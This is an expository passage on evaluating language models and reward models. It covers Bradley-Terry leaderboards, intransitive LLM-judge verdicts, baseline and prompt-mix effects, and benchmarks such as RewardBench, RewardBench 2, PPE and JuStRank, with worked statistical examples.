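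The drawback is that this method assumes one number per model determines the win rate for every pairing. With 100 comparisons for each pair of A, B and C, the fitted scores are about 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20. These scores reproduce the models' totals of 105, 110 and 85 wins, but the predicted win rate for each pair is off by about 12 percentage points. For example, A's predicted win rate against B is 48 percent, but its actual win rate is 60 percent.

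Which of the three ranks first then depends on which comparison is missing. If nobody compares A with C, the other two results imply that A beats C about 78 percent of the time, when the true figure is 45 percent, and A ranks first. C ranks first if nobody compares B with C, and B ranks first if nobody compares A with B.

Real leaderboards deviate much less than this. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the assumption on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and finds that it fails most clearly between closely related models. Votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict, and votes between different sizes of one generation are 1.26 times as decisive. The proposed explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters decide on those details alone. If the 1.37 factor multiplies the log-odds, a predicted win rate of 55 percent becomes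 about 57 percent. A correction with four to six parameters predicts held-out votes better but hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. The error is small, but it affects the comparison developers care about most, a new version against the old one, so it makes sense to run that comparison directly.

### How a cycle arises

A cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 30 percent of annotators rank the three models A, B, C, 40 percent rank them B, C, A, 15 percent C, A, B, and 15 percent A, C, B. Their votes add up to exactly the percentages in the example. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. The four groups could also be four kinds of prompt, with a single judge who ranks the models differently on each.

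*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the idea to a single language model, treating its choices as a weighted mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings plus some 50/50 random choices. The fitting method recovers mixtures of up to four rankings accurately but is less accurate with five.

A scalar reward model gives each answer a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that if A's answer scores above B's and B's above C's, then A's must score above C's. When majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, the model must therefore get at least one of the three pairs wrong, however well it is trained. A general preference model instead predicts the preference for each pair without first giving each answer a single score.

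### Measured intransitivity in LLM judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such inconsistencies in two OpenAI judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They showed the judge pairs of answers from 20 models to AlpacaEval's prompts, twice in each order, and averaged the four preferences. They treated an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie. For a given set of three models, they counted the prompts on which no ranking fit all three verdicts. These included full cycles and cases such as A beating B while C ties with both.

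As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0 percent of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5 percent when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent in both cases. Most of these inconsistencies involve ties. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, both judges were inconsistent on less than 3 percent of prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer looked clearly worse.

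Their explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly chooses an answer by its position, so averaging its verdicts over the two orders gives a preference near 50 percent on many pairs. Without the tie band, its other biases determine the verdicts on those pairs, and can do so consistently. Transitive verdicts therefore don't prove that a judge is good, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also perfectly transitive.

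Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias and the judge's reasoning both cause inconsistency. Their standard set-up provides little evidence for the second cause. On the closest set of three models, GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 68 of the 805 prompts, and swapping the two answers had changed at least one verdict on 67 of those. Asking the judge to reason before deciding raised the total to 153, even though the order of the answers then affected its verdicts less.

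Averaging over all the prompts removed every full cycle among the 20 models, though a cycle did appear when Xu and colleagues kept only one call per pair, in random order. Smaller deviations from the Bradley-Terry model remained after averaging. GPT-4 Turbo won 50 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, so Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72 percent. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4o is therefore four points when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline and zero when GPT-4o is.

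When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout. This figure makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because two adjacent models separated by a fraction of a point can swap places and both lose their rank.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores. AlpacaEval's length adjustment had already raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.814 to 0.950, and their method raised it to 0.964, so an evaluator with limited time should adjust for length first. Comparing all pairs also means running 190 pairs for 20 models. They also describe a scheme that needs fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with opponents near its current estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, this takes about five opponents per new model and gives almost the same ranking.

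### Choosing a baseline

Even when every baseline would rank the models in the same order in the long run, some baselines need far fewer comparisons to show that order. Take two models with Bradley-Terry scores of 0 and 0.5. Against a baseline with a score of 4, they win 1.8 and 2.9 percent of the time, and chance could easily hide a gap that small. Against a baseline with a score of 0.25, they win 44 and 56 percent of the time.

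In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of baseline affects model rankings on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts. Five LLM judges compared all pairs of 22 models, making about 866,000 comparisons in total. For each judge, the team ranked the models by their results against one baseline, repeated this with every model as the baseline, and compared each ranking with the one based on all pairs.

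Kendall's correlation measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model from Google, with a correlation of 0.957, which means about 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818, with about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Very weak baselines also did badly.

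The strongest model can be a poor baseline, even though it seems to set a high standard, because a prompt on which every other model loses doesn't help rank them. o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. For an average pair of models, the verdicts against o3 differed on only 45 percent of prompts, compared with 61 percent against o3 Mini, the best baseline on this measure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55–45 difference between two models would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the baseline and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

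Even a good baseline can only recover the ranking the judge would have produced by comparing every pair of models. Correlations with Chatbot Arena's human ranking averaged 0.48, ranging from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B, so the judge's rankings differed considerably from people's whichever baseline the team used. The team advises comparing models directly if there are at most three or if one is a natural reference, such as the system now in use. Otherwise, it suggests using a model that ranks near the middle as the baseline.

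### The mix of prompts

Suppose a candidate wins 80 percent of comparisons on coding prompts and 40 percent on writing prompts. If a quarter of the prompts are about coding, its overall win rate is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 percent. If half are, it is 60 percent. A rival that wins 55 percent on both kinds is ahead in the first test and behind in the second. The order changes when coding reaches 37.5 percent of the prompts. In general, if topic $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the prompts and the candidate's win rate on it is $W_k$,

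$$W = \sum_k q_k W_k$$

The prompt mix can also make the choice of opponent change which candidate ranks higher, even when the judge's preferences contain no cycles. In an example with two equally common prompts on which Bradley-Terry describes the judge perfectly, an uneven candidate scores 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other, while a steady candidate scores 1.2 on both. Against an opponent that scores 0 on both, the steady candidate has the higher win rate, 77 percent to 73. Against an opponent that scores 3 on both, the uneven candidate has the higher win rate, 27 percent to 14, because it wins half the time on the prompt where it also scores 3. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only the best possible candidate is sure to lead against every opponent.

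In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the prompts in a public release of Chatbot Arena data, which contains 135,634 judgments of 53 models from April to July 2025. They used a language model to summarise each prompt, then grouped the summaries into 400 clusters under 53 broader topics. Programming and software made up about 30 percent of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner on 79 percent of those. About 205 prompts asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". Nobody designed this mix of prompts, and few companies would receive a similar mix from their customers.

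The overall ranking predicted the rankings for some topics well and others poorly. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but 0.70 for web front ends and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

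Some of this variation must be chance, since topics with few votes have noisier rankings and some surprising results are expected among about 2,800 combinations of model and topic. The mathematics result is too large to be explained by chance. MiniMax-M1's win rate in mathematics differed from its win rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors, and the model ranked fourth in mathematics for giving correct answers.

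### A ranking for each prompt

Splitting votes by topic soon leaves too few in each topic for a stable ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.6 percent of Chatbot Arena prompts concern SQL. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so an SQL ranking would require between 500,000 and 830,000 votes across all topics.

They instead predict a ranking for each prompt from its text. They take an existing language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a Bradley-Terry score for each candidate.

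The system was trained on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes involving 130 models, with the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the recorded winner. Unlike a reward model, which scores an answer without information about who wrote it, this system uses the prompt and the identities of the competing models but not their answers. It can therefore rank the models on a new prompt before any of them has responded.

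Frick and colleagues tested the system on 41,507 held-out comparisons among 34 models. They compared its average penalty with those of a single average ranking and a constant prediction, equivalent to a coin flip. The best version improved on the average ranking several times as much as the average ranking improved on the coin flip.

A gain of that size makes sense if models differ more by prompt than they do overall. Suppose one model beats another in 80 percent of comparisons on half the prompts and 30 percent on the other half, which averages to 55 percent. Predicting a 50 percent chance every time gives an average penalty of 0.693. Using the overall rate lowers the penalty only to 0.688, while using the rate for each prompt lowers it to 0.556. The multiple is large partly because an average ranking barely improves predictions for closely matched models, so a large multiple doesn't mean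 the predictions are nearly perfect.

The team also used the predictions to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. The best version of this router scored 1389 on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, against 1364 for the best single model. On the Arena's scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 percent of direct comparisons. All four versions they deployed beat the best single model. The top-scoring version was not the largest, and Frick and colleagues attribute its unexpectedly high score to statistical variation. On LiveBench, a test whose questions have checkable answers, the largest router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2. The method clearly picks up what Arena voters like about different models on different prompts, but there is much less evidence that it finds the model most likely to be correct.

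Frick and colleagues rank models for a particular set of prompts, such as a company's past requests, by predicting the win probability for every pair of models on every prompt and fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to the predictions. They prefer this to averaging each model's scores across prompts, because a higher average score doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. For Chinese-language and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from actual votes. The method needs no new votes, but its predictions are based on 1.5 million old ones and may be less reliable for topics that those votes barely cover.

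Avelar Menendez and colleagues use a simpler statistical model, which gives each candidate model a base score plus an adjustment for every tag on the prompt, such as code, mathematics or creativity. They fit it to ten models from the data release that Jung and colleagues studied, and add a 95 percent interval for each model's rank.

A few contrasts were clear. On a mixture of tags representing complex coding, Alibaba's Qwen-Max ranked second, with an interval from first to third, and xAI's Grok-4 ranked last. On a creative mixture, Grok-4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ranked ninth. Grok-4's interval covered a single rank in both cases. Most other intervals were wide, and on prompts tagged only as mathematics, six of the ten models could have ranked first.

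These results also depend on the assumption that the effects of tags are additive. Grok-4 ranked fifth on prompts tagged only as code but fell to last on the complex coding mixture, which adds five more tags. Real coding requests usually carry several tags, so the single-tag ranking applies to an unusual kind of prompt.

### One average or separate results

An average win rate is useful to someone who knows their mix of uses and has to choose one model for all of them. If a company samples prompts from its own logs, for example, the average estimates how often its users would prefer the new model. It uses every judgment, so it is as precise as the budget allows. The company would need a breakdown by topic only if it could use different models for different requests, or if a failure on one topic did much more harm than a failure on another.

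The case for reporting results separately by topic is much stronger for public leaderboards, because their readers have different needs. An average over prompts that are 30 percent coding suits neither a novelist nor a programmer. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose topics, set their weights and watch the ranking change, and they tried it with ten practitioners. However, each topic has only a fraction of the judgments. For a win rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 3.5 points with 800 prompts and about 15 points with 40 prompts on one topic. Someone who searches 50 such topics for the best model will often pick one that scored well by chance.

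A sensible compromise is to publish the win rate and number of judgments for a few broad topics chosen in advance, along with the overall average and the weights used to compute it. Readers can then apply their own weights, as long as they also recalculate the uncertainty. If 600 of the 800 prompts are about writing and 200 are about coding, the margin of error for a reader whose work is 90 percent coding is about 6 points instead of 3.5, because nearly all of the estimate comes from the 200 coding prompts.

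## Testing a reward model against human preferences

An evaluator can check whether a reward model agrees with people on individual pairs of answers, whether it ranks candidate models in the order people would, and whether a language model trained on its scores writes answers that people prefer. Agreement on pairs takes by far the least work to measure, so the best-known benchmarks report it. But a reward model can do well on pairs and still rank candidate models wrongly or work poorly for training.

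### How errors on pairs affect a ranking

Suppose people prefer candidate A's answer to candidate B's on 55 of 100 prompts, and two reward models score the same answers.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it agrees with people | 80 | 64 |
| People prefer A, but B scores higher | 18 | 18 |
| People prefer B, but A scores higher | 2 | 18 |
| Wins for A | 55 − 18 + 2 = 39 | 55 − 18 + 18 = 55 |

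The first reward model has much the better pairwise accuracy, and a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong candidate. In general, let $W$ be A's win rate among people, $e_A$ the share of prompts with an error against A, and $e_B$ the share with an error against B. Then

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = 1 - (e_A + e_B) \qquad\qquad \text{A's win rate from the scores} = W - (e_A - e_B)$$

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two error shares, while the win rate depends on their difference. The win rate can't be off by more than the total share of errors, so accuracy guarantees the right order only if that share is smaller than the preference margin. A 5-point margin requires accuracy above 95 percent, while a 30-point margin requires accuracy above only 70 percent.

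Errors do less harm when they don't depend on who wrote the answer. If a reward model errs on 36 percent of prompts, regardless of which answer people preferred, A would win an average of 0.64 × 55 + 0.36 × 45 = 51.4 times. A is still ahead, but its lead over 50 has shrunk from 5 points to 1.4, and detecting it takes about 13 times as many prompts. Using more prompts would not correct the result from the first reward model in the table. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) gives a related result for judges that mark each answer separately. If a judge treats every candidate the same way, its marks are enough to identify the ranking when only two marks are possible, but not when there are three or more.

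### RewardBench and its successor

Before RewardBench, researchers tested reward models on validation sets from earlier training projects, such as OpenAI's data on summaries. Lambert and colleagues instead assembled 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, in four sections. Many of the 358 Chat items pair an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. The 456 Chat Hard items include rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different request. In the 740 Safety items, the preferred answer refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words. The 1,431 Reasoning items pair correct code and mathematics with flawed versions. A fifth section reuses older test sets and counts half as much as each of the others.

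When the paper came out, the best open reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0. The sections differ so much in difficulty that an average hides large gaps between a model's section scores. One reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral could tell a strong chatbot from a weak one, scoring 97.8 percent on Chat, but it scored 50.7 percent on Chat Hard, which is close to guessing.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder in two ways. About 70 percent of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased requests from real users, and the team checked that none overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. Outside the Ties section, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score, so guessing yields 25 percent. The final score is the plain average of six sections:

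| Section | Prompts | What decides which answer is right | Score of the top reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models must agree on whether each answer is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria and human annotation | 96.7 |
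| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered request | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

The Ties section contains questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is the top reward model in the paper, with an average score of 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, averaged 79.5 but had the highest mathematics score, 89.8. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests LLM judges on the same benchmark, leaving out the Ties section.

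Leading models on the first RewardBench score 20 or more points lower on the second. Part of the drop arises because the second requires a model to score the right answer above three wrong ones. A reward model that scores the right answer above any one wrong answer 80 percent of the time would score it above all three only 51 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent. In practice the figure is somewhat higher, because the three comparisons share the right answer's score. Some of the drop may also come from developers optimising their models for the first benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect this because the two benchmarks' scores matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those they trained themselves.

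Most of the labels in the two benchmarks come from how the team built or verified the pair, so neither benchmark mainly measures what people like. This avoids a problem that affects every test based on votes.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

If 70 percent of people prefer the first answer in a pair and the test uses one person's choice as the label, the best reward model picks the first answer and is right 70 percent of the time. The ceiling on accuracy over a whole test set is the average size of the majority. Lambert and colleagues estimate this ceiling at 60 to 70 percent for the older preference datasets.

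It is tempting to take the rate at which two annotators agree as the ceiling, but the ceiling can be higher. On that 70/30 pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If two annotators agree on a share $q$ of the pairs on average, then

$$q \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2q - 1}}{2}$$

When annotators agree 65 percent of the time, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 65 and 77 percent. It is 65 percent if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 77 percent if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Given only the agreement rate, a reward model with 70 percent accuracy could be at the ceiling or as much as 7 points below it.

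Disagreement among annotators also makes reward models look more alike than they are. Suppose each label has a 30 percent chance of contradicting the majority. A reward model that matches the majority on 90 percent of pairs will agree with 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 percent of the labels, and one that matches it on 80 percent will agree with 62 percent, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 4. Labeling each pair by the majority of several votes would restore some of the difference.

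### Scoring judges by how they rank candidates

Votes from a public arena can test both a reward model's agreement with individual preferences and its ranking of language models, because they record which model wrote each answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a language model on human preferences.) One half of PPE consists of 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. The team computed each reward model's accuracy on these votes, excluding ties, and the ranking of the 20 models implied by its scores.

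Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of everything tested, 56.6 percent, but its ranking of the 20 models was closer to the human one than any other reward model's. Its ranking's Kendall correlation with the human one was 0.84, which means that about 15 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. A rule that favours the longer answer was more accurate, at 59.8 percent, but put about 67 pairs in the wrong order. Skywork and the length rule are real counterparts to the two reward models in the invented example. The length rule's errors fall mainly on models that write briefly, while Skywork's errors must largely cancel out across models.

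*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of how well judges rank models. In it, 48 judges scored answers from 63 candidate models to 500 difficult prompts. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 were ten LLMs, each with four kinds of judging instructions. The paper combines each judge's scores into a ranking of the candidate models and compares it with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts.

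Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was the best judge when it rated each answer on a five-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". Its Kendall correlation was 0.83, so it put roughly 170 of the 1,953 pairs of candidates in the wrong order. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. How the judge was instructed to assess answers mattered almost as much as the choice of LLM. Rating answers one at a time generally produced better rankings than comparing each with an answer from a fixed baseline model, though not with GPT-4o.

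Judges that did better on RewardBench did not always rank candidates better. Gera and colleagues attribute the possible mismatch to how a judge's errors are distributed across candidates. A judge that overrates one candidate will rank that candidate too high, even if it makes few mistakes on the others. They also describe some judges as more decisive than others. A decisive judge exaggerates the gap between strong and weak candidates, which distorts win rates but not necessarily their order. They add that their instructions to the LLM judges differed slightly from RewardBench's, and that some reward models may have been overfitted to that benchmark. Judge and human rankings may also disagree because the human ranking comes from different prompts and answers than the ones the judges saw.

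In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave LLM judges the same answers people had voted on. Five judges compared the pairs of answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes among nine candidates, in both orders. Their Kendall correlations with the human ranking were 0.17, 0.67, 0.67, 0.89 and 0.89. Before collecting the results, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

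The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, often disagreed with individual voters. They scored 0.27 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they picked the same winner as people for 22 of the 23 pairs of candidates that had a statistically clear winner. They needed only 25 verdicts to do this reliably for all 22, while eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes. The worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, reached a clear verdict on only 14 of the 23 pairs and agreed with people on seven. On 16 pairs, it failed to settle on the human winner even with samples of up to 100 verdicts. Averaging more verdicts removes random error but not bias, and Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than human voters did.

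However, these rankings cover only nine candidates. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of ties and agreement as the real judges but purely random errors, and every real judge's correlation fell within the simulated range. A poor ranking of so few candidates therefore doesn't prove bias without further evidence, such as Luna's lean towards one developer.

They also tested the common precaution of trusting a result only if a judge from another company repeats it. Luna and Haiku agreed on a winner for eight of the 23 pairs and were right on seven of those. Haiku and Flash-Lite were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other gained nothing.

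### Training a language model on the scores

Frick and colleagues then tested which measurements predict training results. They chose nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench and used each to train a copy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored these answers. Its top answer became the preferred one, and an answer at a randomly drawn lower rank became the rejected one, with the same draw for all nine reward models. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The nine runs differed only in the reward model.

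For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained models with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which comes to about 2,000 comparisons per model. The last column gives the resulting Bradley-Terry scores on the Arena's scale, each with a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points:

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on human votes | Kendall correlation with the human ranking of 20 models | Arena score after training |
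|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.78 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.57 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.52 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.77 | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.56 | 1173 |
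| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.68 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the original. The best trained model would beat the worst in about 56 percent of direct comparisons, so the choice of reward model had a modest effect.

PPE has twelve metrics. Seven use the human votes: accuracy, two rank correlations (Spearman's and Kendall's), a correlation between the predicted and actual win rates of each model against the others, and three measures of how well a reward model's confidence matches the human results. The other five use 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from a single language model, some right and some wrong. Two of these five metrics, accuracy on pairs and the area under the ROC curve, measure how well the reward model's scores separate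 right answers from wrong ones. The other three track how often the highest-scoring answer is correct as the number of answers to choose from grows from 1 to 32.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, and 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The two rank correlations barely predicted the Arena scores. Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics was the most informative. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

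The rank correlations failed partly because a reward model only compares answers by the same language model during this training, so it never uses its ability to tell strong models from weak ones. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the tests with checkable answers also compare answers from a single model, and they predicted the final vote less well than accuracy on votes about different models did. Accuracy may have predicted it better simply because the accuracy test and the final vote came from the same website, with similar prompts and voters with similar tastes.

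### What nine reward models can show

A correlation of 0.77 over nine cases has a 95 percent interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. A measured correlation of zero over nine cases has an interval from −0.66 to 0.66, so the rank correlations may be more useful than they looked.

Even that interval is too optimistic. The team compared 74 combinations of metric and prompt category. If none had predictive value and all were independent, three or four would still be expected to show a correlation beyond ±0.67 by chance. They aren't independent, so the exact number is uncertain. The largest correlation of so many is also likely to be an overestimate. In addition, the team trained only one language model with each reward model, and the margins of error reflect the number of votes but not how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

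The two Athene models account for most of the relationship between accuracy and Arena results. The correlation between those columns in the table is 0.71 across all nine reward models, but only 0.28 among the other seven. Both Athene models come from the same developer, and several PPE authors worked on them, so they are hardly two independent pieces of evidence.

The negative result for RewardBench also needs careful interpretation, because the team picked its nine reward models from the top of that leaderboard, where scores differ little. A test can separate good reward models from bad ones and still be useless for ordering the best nine.

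The experiment provides stronger evidence as a source of counterexamples, which don't require a correlation. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 models more accurately than any other reward model did, but the model trained on its scores came out 43 points below the best. That gap is far larger than the margin of error, so it shows that a reward model's accuracy at ranking models doesn't guarantee good results when it is used for training.

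Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, though they measured the results mostly with standard tests instead of human votes. They first tried best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per prompt. Across 113 reward models, the score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tests. Many of the 113 are variants the team trained itself, so the effective number is smaller, but this is still much stronger evidence than nine cases.

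Malik and colleagues also tested 17 reward models in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training method in which the reward model scores new answers from the language model as the language model learns. Very low benchmark scores were associated with poor results. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced about equally good language models, as long as they came from the same model family as the language model being trained and had learned from similar prompts. When either condition was not met, results dropped sharply, even for reward models with top scores. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model rather than simply download the model.

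It isn't clear how far that explanation applies to PPE. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B is from the same Llama 3.1 family as the language model in that experiment, but training with this reward model brought no improvement, while the unrelated InternLM2-7B-Reward did well. DPO on stored answers may be less sensitive than PPO to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

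Most pairs in a fixed test set say nothing about which of two good reward models is better, because both get them right. The Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition, which Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, introduced, spends its labels only on pairs that divide them. It starts with unlabelled prompts and several answers to each. The method rescales every reward model's scores so that its lowest score in the whole collection is 0 and its highest is 1. For two reward models $r_1$ and $r_2$ and two answers $y$ and $z$, the discrepancy is

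$$D = \big|\,[r_1(x,y) - r_1(x,z)] - [r_2(x,y) - r_2(x,z)]\,\big|$$

If the first reward model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3 and the second scores them 0.4 and 0.6, the discrepancy is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. A referee decides which answer is better, and a reward model wins if it agrees with the referee and the other doesn't. A Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

Luo and colleagues ran the competition on ten reward models, using 1,000 prompts with five answers each. They took the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, so the referee decided 450 cases instead of all 10,000 pairs of answers. The ranking stayed much the same over five runs with different prompts, but rankings were unstable when the ten cases per pair of reward models were chosen at random.

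The results differ greatly from those of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads RewardBench 2, came last here and agreed with the referee on 24.9 percent of its cases. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on PPE's human votes, came first with 91.6 percent.

A reward model with an agreement rate of 24.9 percent can still be better than guessing. When two reward models pick opposite answers, one is right and the other is wrong, so the rates must average about 50 percent however good the models are. The largest disagreements also may not be typical. Suppose two reward models differ on 500 of 10,000 pairs, and the first is right on 300 of those but wrong on the ten with the largest discrepancy. The first is more accurate by one percentage point, yet it loses the competition 10–0. That result would be useful to someone worried about rare, extreme errors,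 but misleading to someone choosing a reward model for everyday use.

The rescaling could also affect which reward model wins. A single extremely low score stretches a model's range and shrinks all its other score differences. The pairs with the largest discrepancies are then those on which the other model is most confident, and it will usually do well on them.

The judge was an LLM, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose instructions listed seven qualities, including accuracy, conciseness and depth. To check its judgments, Luo and colleagues gave 200 of the cases to two other LLMs and three language-processing researchers. The LLMs agreed with one another on 94.5 to 96 percent of the cases, and Claude matched the researchers' majority on 94.5 percent. This agreement suggests that Claude made few careless mistakes. An error rate of 5 or 6 percent could easily swap ninth and tenth place, which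 are about one case apart, but is unlikely to explain the gap between first and last.

Agreement between the three researchers and the LLMs is less reassuring about taste, because researchers in one field may share preferences with the LLMs that ordinary users don't. In one published case, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork reward model preferred the shorter answer and the referee preferred the fuller one. Luo and colleagues classify the reward model's choice as a length bias, but a reader in a hurry might well agree with it. If the lowest-ranked reward models are ones that favor short answers, the ranking partly reflects the referee's own preference about length.

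The obvious remedy would be to have people judge all 450 cases, which the method makes practical. Intended users would be better judges than specialists, and ideally several would vote on each case, because people may also disagree about pairs chosen to make reward models disagree.

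## How far a reward model's scores depend on the prompt

A reward model should score an answer as a reply to a particular prompt. An evaluator can measure how far it does so by keeping the answer fixed and removing, replacing, or rewording the prompt. A good answer should score lower under an unrelated prompt and about the same under a paraphrase. It is less clear how the score should change when the prompt is removed.

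Scoring each text once is enough for a scalar reward model, because it returns the same score for the same text, apart from small numerical errors. Any larger change in score must come from a change in the text. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored answers with three reward models on a different type of GPU and at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or above. For two LLM judges, whose ratings can vary from run to run, they averaged ten ratings per answer.

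### The part that pairwise accuracy misses

Take any reward model $r$ and make a second one, $r'$, by adding an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

The added amount $c(x)$ cancels out of the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't change any predicted preference, as Zhao proved. The two reward models therefore have the same pairwise accuracy on every test set, imply the same win rates, and select the same answer in best-of-N sampling. Even if $c(x)$ were 100 points for every comma in the prompt, no test that compares answers to the same prompt would detect it. Bradley-Terry training doesn't constrain $c(x)$ either, because its loss depends only on the same score differences.

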